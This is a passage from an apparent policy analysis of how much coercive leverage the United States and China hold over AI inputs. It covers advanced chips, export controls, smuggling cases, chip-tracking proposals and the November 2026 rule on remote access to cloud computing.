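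In the worked example, a fall in the controller's share from 95 to 85 percent removes a little over a third of its leverage. The target would still lose about 18 percent of its profits if the controller cut it off, so a small rival makes threats less effective but doesn't make the target safe. The claim that leverage "dissipates rapidly" once the controller's share is down to 85 percent is therefore overstated.

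Leverage depends as much on how easily buyers can switch to substitutes as on market share. A controller with 95 percent of the market for an easily replaced good has leverage of about 0.05, the same as a controller with 37 percent of the market for a finance-like service. Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution, are much less certain than estimates of market share. Clayton and colleagues found that American financial leverage would shrink quickly if σ for finance were 3 or higher instead of 1.78.

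Domestic supply also reduces a foreign controller's leverage. If the country in the example bought half of its finance-like service at home, a foreign controller with 95 percent of the rest would have leverage of about 0.17 instead of 0.31. This estimate uses the economists' assumption that ς is half of σ, which reflects that domestic products are often poor substitutes for foreign ones. A government can therefore reduce the risk of coercion considerably without becoming self-sufficient.

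### Estimates for the United States and China

Clayton and colleagues applied their full formula to 2019 trade and production data. They estimated the leverage of the United States alone, China alone, and the United States with its allies, including the euro area, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Taiwan. The estimates cover all inputs together and use the same scale as the worked example.

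| Target | United States alone | United States and allies | China alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Singapore | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Vietnam | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Brazil | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| India | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| China | 0.01 | 0.04 | n/a |

Finance makes up only about 5 percent of countries' spending on average, but it supplies a large part of American leverage. It accounts for 0.27 of the 0.37 in leverage that the United States and its allies hold over the Emirates. Chinese leverage comes almost entirely from goods, especially manufactures. Large economies that make most things for themselves, such as India and China, are hard to pressure by cutting off supply. China's leverage over the United States was also only about 0.01.

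The table shows losses of profit, not of national income. In the simplest version of the model, profits are a fifth of income, so a country whose firms lose 10 percent of their profits loses about 2 percent of its income. That is still a bad recession for most governments, but it is much less severe than the table may suggest.

The estimates for the United States alone look surprisingly low next to the collapse of the Latvian bank ABLV. The average country bought 22 percent of its imported financial services from the United States and 78 percent from the United States and its allies together. Part of the reason is that when a Ghanaian bank pays a London bank to send dollars abroad, the statistics record a British sale, even though the dollars move through New York. Market share therefore understates the control of a government with jurisdiction over the hub. Clayton and colleagues suspect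 a similar understatement, because payments are probably more concentrated than the broad category of finance they had to use. Fishman thinks the United States can usually make its financial sanctions hurt without help from allies.

For products without such a hub, the figures strongly support forming a coalition. In the simplified formula, raising the controller's share from 22 to 78 percent increases its leverage about sixfold, so each ally that joins can add more leverage than its share of sales would suggest. An ally that refuses can also weaken the coalition disproportionately, because the target can buy from it instead.

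### Why a controller might limit its own demands

Clayton and colleagues use a simplified model to examine how targets can prepare. Every country in the model has a domestic financial service and can also use a better global one run by the controller. Both services improve as more people use them. Governments first decide how much to tax or subsidise each service, and the controller then makes its demands.

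If the controller demands as much as it can, a country that uses the global service ends up no better off than if it had refused its demands and relied on its own service. Using the global service also makes the domestic one worse by drawing users away from it. Each country therefore does best to ban the global service from the start, and when they all do, the controller has no customers and no leverage. The other countries are worse off than if there had been no controller.

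Suppose instead that the controller can commit to taking only a small, fixed fraction of its customers' profits. Countries then keep most of the benefit, so they again let their banks use the global service as much as they would without coercion. The controller collects a little from many customers instead of nothing. Both sides gain, so a controller can benefit from rules that bind only itself. The three economists suggest that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization helped the United States in this way, by reassuring other countries that it would not exploit its position too aggressively.

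The complete break is an extreme result of a deliberately simple model, as the paper acknowledges. Most countries have stayed with the dollar through decades of increasing sanctions, probably because leaving would harm them more than meeting the occasional demand. A controller may therefore be able to use a good deal of coercion before its customers leave, which weakens the case for restraint in the short run. The losses also build up slowly and may fall on a later government.

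Governments also find it hard to make such a promise believable. Every American president this century has imposed sanctions at roughly twice the rate of the one before, according to Fishman, although officials have warned about overuse since 2016. Fishman doubts that presidents will restrain themselves and wants Congress to require its own approval for sanctions on more sectors.

FATF's action plans give listed governments some reassurance, because they limit what those governments have to do. If an AI body controlled access to an important input, similar limits might make countries more willing to depend on that input. Countries would have less reason to join if the controlling states could later threaten to cut off access to win a trade dispute.

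The self-restraint result applies to coercion but not to denial. Fishman uses Taiwan to show how the two conflict. To deter a Chinese invasion, the United States should let China become more dependent on American technology and threaten to cut off access only if China invades, but to make an invasion less likely to succeed, it should cut off access now.

### Where the formula can mislead

The formula measures only the target's loss. In the model, the controller loses nothing because it punishes one tiny firm at a time. Real controllers lose sales and may risk much wider damage, as with BNP Paribas. Fishman's third test, whether the harm is lopsided, therefore has to be assessed separately.

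The estimate also describes the medium run, in which firms can rearrange all their purchases after a cut-off but cannot build a new industry. The damage may be far greater than estimated in the first weeks, because contracts and software take time to change, and far smaller after ten years. No single σ fits masks, for example, which would need a low value for the spring of 2020 and a high one for the following year.

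The model also holds world prices fixed, on the assumption that the target is too small to affect them, so the remaining suppliers can serve their new customers without charging more or running out of capacity. This is reasonable for one small country, but less so when a coalition cuts off a large economy, or many small ones at once, and they all turn to the same few suppliers. The formula would then understate the harm.

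How much firms spend on an input can be a poor guide to its importance. In this version of the model, firms that lose an input can partly make up for it by using more of other inputs. But if nothing else can do the job, losing even a cheap input could stop production. AI could be replaceable or not, depending on how a firm uses it. A company that uses AI to draft letters can go back to having people write them, while one that has rebuilt its operations around AI agents may no longer have the staff to do the work.

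A government may also refuse a demand that its firms would accept, because it cares about independence or its survival in office as well as profits. In an extension of the model, Clayton and colleagues let the controller put pressure on governments directly. A government then agrees to a political concession only if the concession harms it less than losing the input would. A controller that values such concessions highly enough may sell the input below cost, because cheap supplies make other countries more dependent on it.

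Nobody has estimated these numbers for AI inputs. The most detailed version of the study divides the economy into 45 sectors, none of which is AI. Advanced chips are part of "computer, electronic and optical equipment", along with many products that are much easier to replace. σ for that sector is 6.4 in one set of estimates and 8.1 in another. For information technology services, which would include cloud computing, the economists had no estimate and used their default of 6. Applying the formula to AI is therefore only an illustration. Market shares are available for some inputs, but σ would be a guess, and choosing 1.78 instead of 6 makes the estimated leverage more than six times as large.

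## Advanced chips

A few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate every stage of advanced chip production, and one stage has a single supplier.

### Four stages, few suppliers

Design is the least concentrated stage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Nvidia's provide more than half of the world's AI computing power. For a government seeking leverage, the combined American share matters more than Nvidia's, because a buyer in a dispute with Nvidia can go to AMD. Huawei is the only designer on that list from outside the United States, so a buyer cut off by the US government has to go to China.

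TSMC manufactures nearly all of the American designs. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, puts TSMC's capacity below 7 nanometres at more than 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

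ASML has a monopoly in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Factories can make 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet machines, but they have to expose the same layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. SMIC uses this method because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI processors need, and Micron has the rest, according to Goujon and colleagues.

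A country that wants finished chips needs only one willing seller, but nearly all the sellers are American. Huawei has tried to export small numbers of its Ascend AI chips to the Gulf and Southeast Asia, with little success. In the simplified leverage formula, a controller with 98 percent of supply would lose about 40 percent of its leverage if a rival's share rose from 2 to 10 percent, regardless of how easy substitution is. Even modest Chinese exports would therefore significantly reduce American leverage.

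Withholding chips also costs the controller little at present. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* reports that processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand still exceeds supply. As long as the shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell a refused customer's chips to someone else.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for sensitive goods that leave the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, for foreign-made goods that have never been there. The rule covers an item made directly with specified American technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need a BIS licence.

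BIS publishes the policy it applies to each kind of licence. Under a "presumption of denial" an exporter can expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each sale. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with specified goods. For some of them, including Huawei, it applies a broader version of the foreign direct product rule. That version ended Huawei's orders from TSMC in 2020.

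As with dollar payments, a small American contribution brings a foreign chip sale under American law. But each dollar payment goes through a New York bank, whereas the American contribution to a chip comes before the sale, and no American firm has to be involved after delivery.

The rule also works only if the manufacturer knows who the customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese design firm after a TSMC-made chip turned up in a Huawei AI processor.

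### Denial to China, with interruptions

The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and went on selling to China. A year later BIS closed that loophole and barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

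Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip slow enough to stay within the limits but with enough memory to run AI models well. The Trump administration halted those sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese technology companies were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s worth over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem* by IFP, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales. IFP also argued that Tencent had already put H20s in a facility used to train a large model.

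In December 2025 the administration announced that it would also allow the H200, a much stronger chip. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that on 13 January 2026 BIS moved H200 licences from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips would travel through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

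Very few H200s reached China. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Much of the resistance came from Beijing, which had also discouraged companies from buying the H20. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that in August Beijing let in some H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under case-by-case import licences. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

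IFP suggests that Beijing may have imposed earlier restrictions of this kind either to protect the market for domestic chips or to hold out for better American ones. Beijing still limited the H200, which was a better chip, and this favours the first explanation. Its conduct resembles the pre-emptive bans in Clayton and colleagues' model, although Chinese firms clearly still want the chips.

On 16 November 2026, BIS tightened the rules again. The next day, Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China, although the US government still allowed the sales.

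### What China can make itself

SMIC reserves nearly all of its 7-nanometre capacity for Huawei's phone processors and Chinese AI chips. Goujon and colleagues estimate that SMIC could make enough processors for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if AI gets a quarter of that capacity and many chips are defective. If AI gets half the capacity and half the chips work, their estimate rises above 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and has been expanding since.

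The higher figure assumes that China can get the memory it needs. The United States bans HBM sales to China, so Chinese chipmakers are using up limited stockpiles. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) planned to begin mass production of HBM3, an older generation, in 2026, but it has yet to show it can supply large quantities. It is stronger in ordinary memory, where its share of world capacity has risen from 10 to over 16 percent since 2024 and its products are two to three years behind the leaders. Goujon and colleagues therefore consider memory, rather than processors, the likely limit on Chinese AI chips.

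Huawei's flagship system also uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power. China has plenty of electricity, so this mainly handicaps Huawei's exports to countries that don't.

The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share by number of chips was about 18 percent, so its average chip is much weaker. These estimates rely on customs records and on the packaging of nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. They count chips by where they ended up, so they leave out computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

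A Chinese estimate is much higher, with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering putting China at 21 percent of global computing capacity and the United States at 46 percent, according to Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. That figure probably includes a lot of ordinary computing. A comparison of two sites supports the lower estimate. Cottier, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

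China's government is trying to make better use of the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network that pools computing power much like an electricity grid. This is useful for running models, but training a large model works best when the chips are close together.

### Two policies and the gap in 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared two possible US policies. It measured the gap in computing power by dividing the amount installed in the United States by the total available to Chinese firms, at home or abroad.

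Under the transactional policy, President Trump allows Chinese firms to use American computing power abroad but steers them to large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, the government enforces its bans on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium tested each policy assuming first slow and then fast growth in Chinese chip production.

| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
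|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold (the peak) | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict | 12-fold (up from 6-fold) | 17-fold | 5-fold |

By these figures, with slow domestic growth, China would have a fifth of the American total in 2030 under the transactional policy and a seventeenth under the strict one, about 70 percent less. With fast growth, the loss would be about 40 percent. These rough estimates assume that the American total is the same under both policies, and they compare two long-term policies rather than measure the effect of a sudden ban.

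In these results, Chinese factory growth matters as much as American policy. A strict policy with fast Chinese growth produces the same 5-fold gap as a transactional policy with slow growth. Rhodium expects neither policy in pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will probably keep the US government from committing to one.

### Why a chip is different from a dollar payment

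Suppose Ghana's government buys 1,000 advanced chips for a national data centre, and the United States later refuses to sell it more. Unlike a bank that loses its correspondent account, the data centre would run as before. Ghana couldn't expand it or easily replace broken chips, and it might lose software updates and repairs, but its hospitals and ministries could keep using the models they already had.

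Older chips can remain useful even at the frontier. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, according to IFP. IFP also found that developers had kept using earlier generations to train frontier models for roughly four years.

A cut-off from advanced chips harms a country by making it fall behind others. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* calculates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts recent growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at a rate between those two, a country that gets no new chips would have 30 to 40 percent of its former share of the world total after one year, and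 9 to 16 percent after two. This would be disastrous for a company trying to train the world's best model, but it might barely affect a ministry that uses AI to translate documents.

The threat to refuse chip sales is stronger than the chips' long life suggests, because installed computing power is growing quickly. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the chips added next year will have one and a half times the computing power of all those already installed. A target that wants to keep up would lose more from being refused chips next year than it gained from all its earlier purchases. The threat would weaken if growth slowed.

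Each delivery also reduces the controller's leverage. A government could promise safety rules in return for chips, install the chips, and then drop the rules. The controller could refuse further orders but could not take back the chips it had already delivered. Buyers who expect a dispute have a reason to stock up, as Chinese firms did with foreign memory chips.

The machines that make chips create a more continuous dependence. Lithography, deposition and etching tools need regular maintenance and spare parts, much of it from the foreign companies that built them. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted equipment in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues expect the machines to degrade and eventually fail without servicing. The pressure would still build more slowly than in banking, and it can only be used against countries with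 chip factories.

### Megaspeed and the problem of knowing the customer

Denial also depends on keeping the chips away from people who aren't allowed to have them, which is hard. American officials, for example, have been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reconstructs how the company obtained its chips.

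Three weeks after the October 2023 ban on sales to Chinese-headquartered companies, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. But Alibaba committed to becoming its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. The sellers did not apply for licences because the buyer was Singaporean on paper.

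Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects that one of them was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Selling AI chips to Chinese-owned firms inside the United States did not require a licence. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, three years after Nvidia certified it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nobody has said publicly how many of the chips reached China.

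Trade records give some sense of the wider smuggling problem. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

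Both estimates are uncertain. Countries often record the same shipment differently, and customs categories mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the servers were AI servers because prices averaged $350,000 to $450,000, and ordinary servers rarely cost that much. The evidence is good enough to conclude that diversion has been large, but not to say how large.

Chip sellers often know less about their customers than New York banks know about theirs. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents the chips to somebody else. The penalties have also been smaller. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei. That was BIS's largest penalty of its kind at the time, but about a thirtieth of what BNP Paribas had paid.

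The scandal seems to have changed companies' behaviour more than the penalties did. According to Nanos and colleagues, after the November rule added licence requirements for several third countries, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four of them, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. Nvidia also gave up H200 sales that it could still have made legally. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair as explaining that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". For at least a few weeks, the chip industry did more than the law required, much as banks do when they retreat from risky clients, though this may not last once senators lose interest.

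### Would location checks create a recurring dependence?

The proposed Chip Security Act would help sellers find out where their chips are. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for diversion (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). These checks could rely on inspections, statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

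The timing of the signals can show roughly where a chip is. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a request and gets the answer within four milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 kilometres and can't be in Shanghai. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster. The chip also needs a secret key, so that another machine in Singapore cannot answer for it.

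The Semiconductor Industry Association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them. The other options are weaker. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, reasonably objects that the inspections in the bill are "periodic" rather than surprise ones, which gives smugglers time to move chips back.

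Regular checks would not make buyers depend on the seller the way a bank in Accra depends on New York, because a chip that failed a check would keep working. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the checks would add to the panopticon effect but much less to the chokepoint effect. They would still deter some diversion, because the United States could refuse further sales to a buyer whose chips had moved.

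Chips could create a recurring dependence if they needed new digital permission every month to keep running. The Act calls for a way to locate chips, but not to turn them off. Many governments would refuse to run hospitals or armies on hardware that Washington could disable, and a hacker who stole the means of granting permission could do enormous damage. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any and publicly opposed building "kill switches" into chips.

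Congress is considering the Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, so it may settle the matter soon. In early December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed tighter chip restrictions for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Supporters of tight controls think China cannot soon replace the advanced chips it has lost access to. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Chinese developers' complaints suggest that the shortage hurts. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China trailed the United States mainly in computing power, and that Chinese firms therefore couldn't train models as large as the biggest American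 ones.

Critics answer that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they encouraged self-reliance and pushed Chinese firms to get more from less hardware. Huang has long argued that leaving the Chinese market harms the American industry. Wessner's (2026) *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* is more moderate. It argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so the United States should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment of its own.

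Sales of chipmaking equipment partly support the critics. In the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024, China's five largest toolmakers grew at an average annual rate of 36 percent, while the five leading foreign firms' sales in China fell by 3 percent a year. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes storage chips, is a clearer case. After the United States put YMTC on the Entity List in 2022, it turned to Chinese toolmakers, which now reportedly supply over half its equipment. By early 2026 it had 13 percent of the world market. But storage chips rely less on advanced lithography, and Chinese firms already made usable versions of many of the other tools. The controls probably speed up substitution where a domestic product is nearly good enough. China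 has had much less success replacing EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, where the gap is larger.

In Rhodium's figures, the effect of strict controls on the 2030 gap depends on whether they speed up Chinese production. If they have no effect on production, they widen the gap whether it grows fast or slowly. If they cause production to grow fast instead of slowly, the gap under the strict policy is 5-fold, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. Even then, the United States would have had a larger lead in 2027, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive.

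Beijing's limits on the H20 and H200 weaken the case for selling China more chips. If China pursues self-reliance even when it can buy American chips, sales are unlikely to change that, and they would give its AI companies more computing power in the meantime.

Renewed sales are also a poor basis for coercion, which would work only if Chinese companies believed that supply would continue once Beijing met American demands. They have seen Washington ban sales of the H20 and allow them again three months later. They have also seen Nvidia abandon the H200 within a year of its approval, for reasons unrelated to any change in Chinese policy.

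## Cloud capacity

If Ghana's government had rented its 1,000 chips by the hour from an American cloud company instead of buying them, the chips would sit in the company's data centre, perhaps in Ireland or South Africa. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving Ghana, the hospitals and ministries using the chips could lose access the same afternoon, and could regain it the day after Washington withdrew the order.

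Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that a cloud customer gets only "point-in-time compute power", which the provider can shut off at any time. A customer that is cut off is in much the same position as a bank in Accra that loses its account in New York. The provider also knows how much each customer uses, because it bills by the chip-hour.

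Renting cloud capacity also makes a bargain easier to enforce, because a government that promised safety rules in return for access would have to keep its promise for as long as it needed the service.

A developer that rents several thousand cloud chips for three months to train a model can download the finished model and run it elsewhere on far less hardware. Cutting the developer off at that point delays its next model but doesn't take away the one it has. Cloud access is therefore most comparable to a correspondent account for organisations that need the cloud every day, and less so for a company that rents it for a single training run.

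### Who owns the capacity

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm:

| Company | Share of world spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% |
| Microsoft | 19% |
| Google | 16% |
| Oracle | 4% |
| Alibaba (China) | 4% |
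| SpaceX/xAI | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2% each |

The American companies in the table together have 74 percent of the market, and five other American companies with about 1 percent each bring the total to roughly 79. Alibaba and six smaller Chinese firms have about 10 percent. If the Chinese firms sold only at home, the American share of the market outside China could be as high as 88 percent. No single company is close to a monopoly, so, as with chips, only the US government could block access to most of the market at once.

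These figures cover everything businesses rent, including storage, databases and web hosting, so they don't measure who owns the large clusters that train AI models. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of that is not for rent, since Meta and Google need a great deal themselves.

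Even the leading developers are mostly tenants. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the electrical capacity that OpenAI has disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that the industry uses as a yardstick.)

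Customers of general cloud services and customers of training clusters find it hard to switch providers for different reasons. A hospital that has built its records system around Amazon's database tools may need a year or more to move it, although plenty of other providers would take its business. An AI developer can copy its code and data to another data centre fairly quickly, but few providers have tens of thousands of connected chips to spare.

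In the simplified leverage formula, American leverage depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose that firms in a country with no cloud industry spend 2 percent of their input budget on cloud services, and that American companies supply 79 to 88 percent of those services. With the elasticity of 6 that Clayton and colleagues use for most services, American leverage is only 0.02 to 0.03. With the 1.78 they use for finance, it is 0.16 to 0.22. The lower elasticity is more plausible in the first weeks after a cut-off, before firms have had time to move to other providers. After two years, the higher one is probably closer for general cloud services.

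### The proposal to borrow banks' customer checks

Egan and Heim's paper made an early, detailed case for requiring compute providers to check their customers as banks do, although they credit Microsoft and other researchers with suggesting the idea first. In 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips, and Chinese companies could legally rent remote access to Nvidia processors that they could not legally buy.

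Under this scheme, a provider would have to verify the identity of any customer whose work passed a threshold for the total number of calculations. It would also have to look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order providers to refuse service. Officials would revise the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations.

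A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several cloud providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, with official guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law.

Egan and Heim preferred to restrict only the largest users and specific companies of concern, and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would lead these customers to build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere, and the United States would then lose both the sales and its view of what the customers were doing. They also hoped the checks would help regulators oversee AI development at home and give the United States more leverage to promote AI standards abroad.

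### The November 2026 rule

The US government could not simply use its export rules to ban renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had taken the position since January 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS repeated that position in 2014. By 2026, renting had become what IST called "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls.

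On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access as such, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule does not depend on the bill, because it controls the chips inside the data centre rather than the service the data centre sells. The Treasury, which also runs American financial sanctions, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

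The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, knowing that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a Chinese-owned company in Dublin is included. This remote-access requirement is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, and a separate part of the rule requires licences for chip shipments to five countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026.

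In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to look. Chip exporters and data centres must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including the customers' indirect owners. A seller who accepts a shell company's paperwork without question therefore takes a legal risk.

A volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. If the chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold is about 758 chips. It falls to about 333 chips with Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

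OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents are more than 2,200 times the 758-chip threshold. Still, a customer renting just under the limit could do as much computation in about five months as DeepSeek used to train V3, its December 2024 model. DeepSeek's technical report gives V3's training time as 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s with slower connections. The rule therefore blocks training at today's frontier, but a company willing to wait could still train a model that would have been impressive two years ago.

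TPP measures capacity at a given moment, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting total calculations. Under the rule, a customer can run 700 H100s continuously for years without the data centre needing a licence, but a company that wants to use 2,000 for a weekend exceeds the limit. Capacity is easier to check than total calculations because an operator knows how many chips it has assigned to a customer before the work begins.

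An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster across several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. A Chinese firm might still rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites, 14,000 in all. This would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but would work well for answering users' requests, since each site can run its own copy of a finished model.

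Renting out chips can require a licence even if the chips never move. If a data centre in Spain buys 2,000 H100s to serve Spanish banks, loses their business, and then offers the chips to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. A new owner who had no part in the original purchase would need one too. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products with little American content, but the data centre cannot use that exemption.

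Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. It also makes claims about the legality of earlier deployments, so operators who relied on the 2009 position may not be entirely safe, although Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can rank videos and train language models, so an operator would have to know what its customer's programs do to use the exception safely. Egan and Heim had argued that their scheme would not sacrifice privacy, because the provider only had to measure how much computing a customer used.

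### What happens to a data centre that breaks the rule

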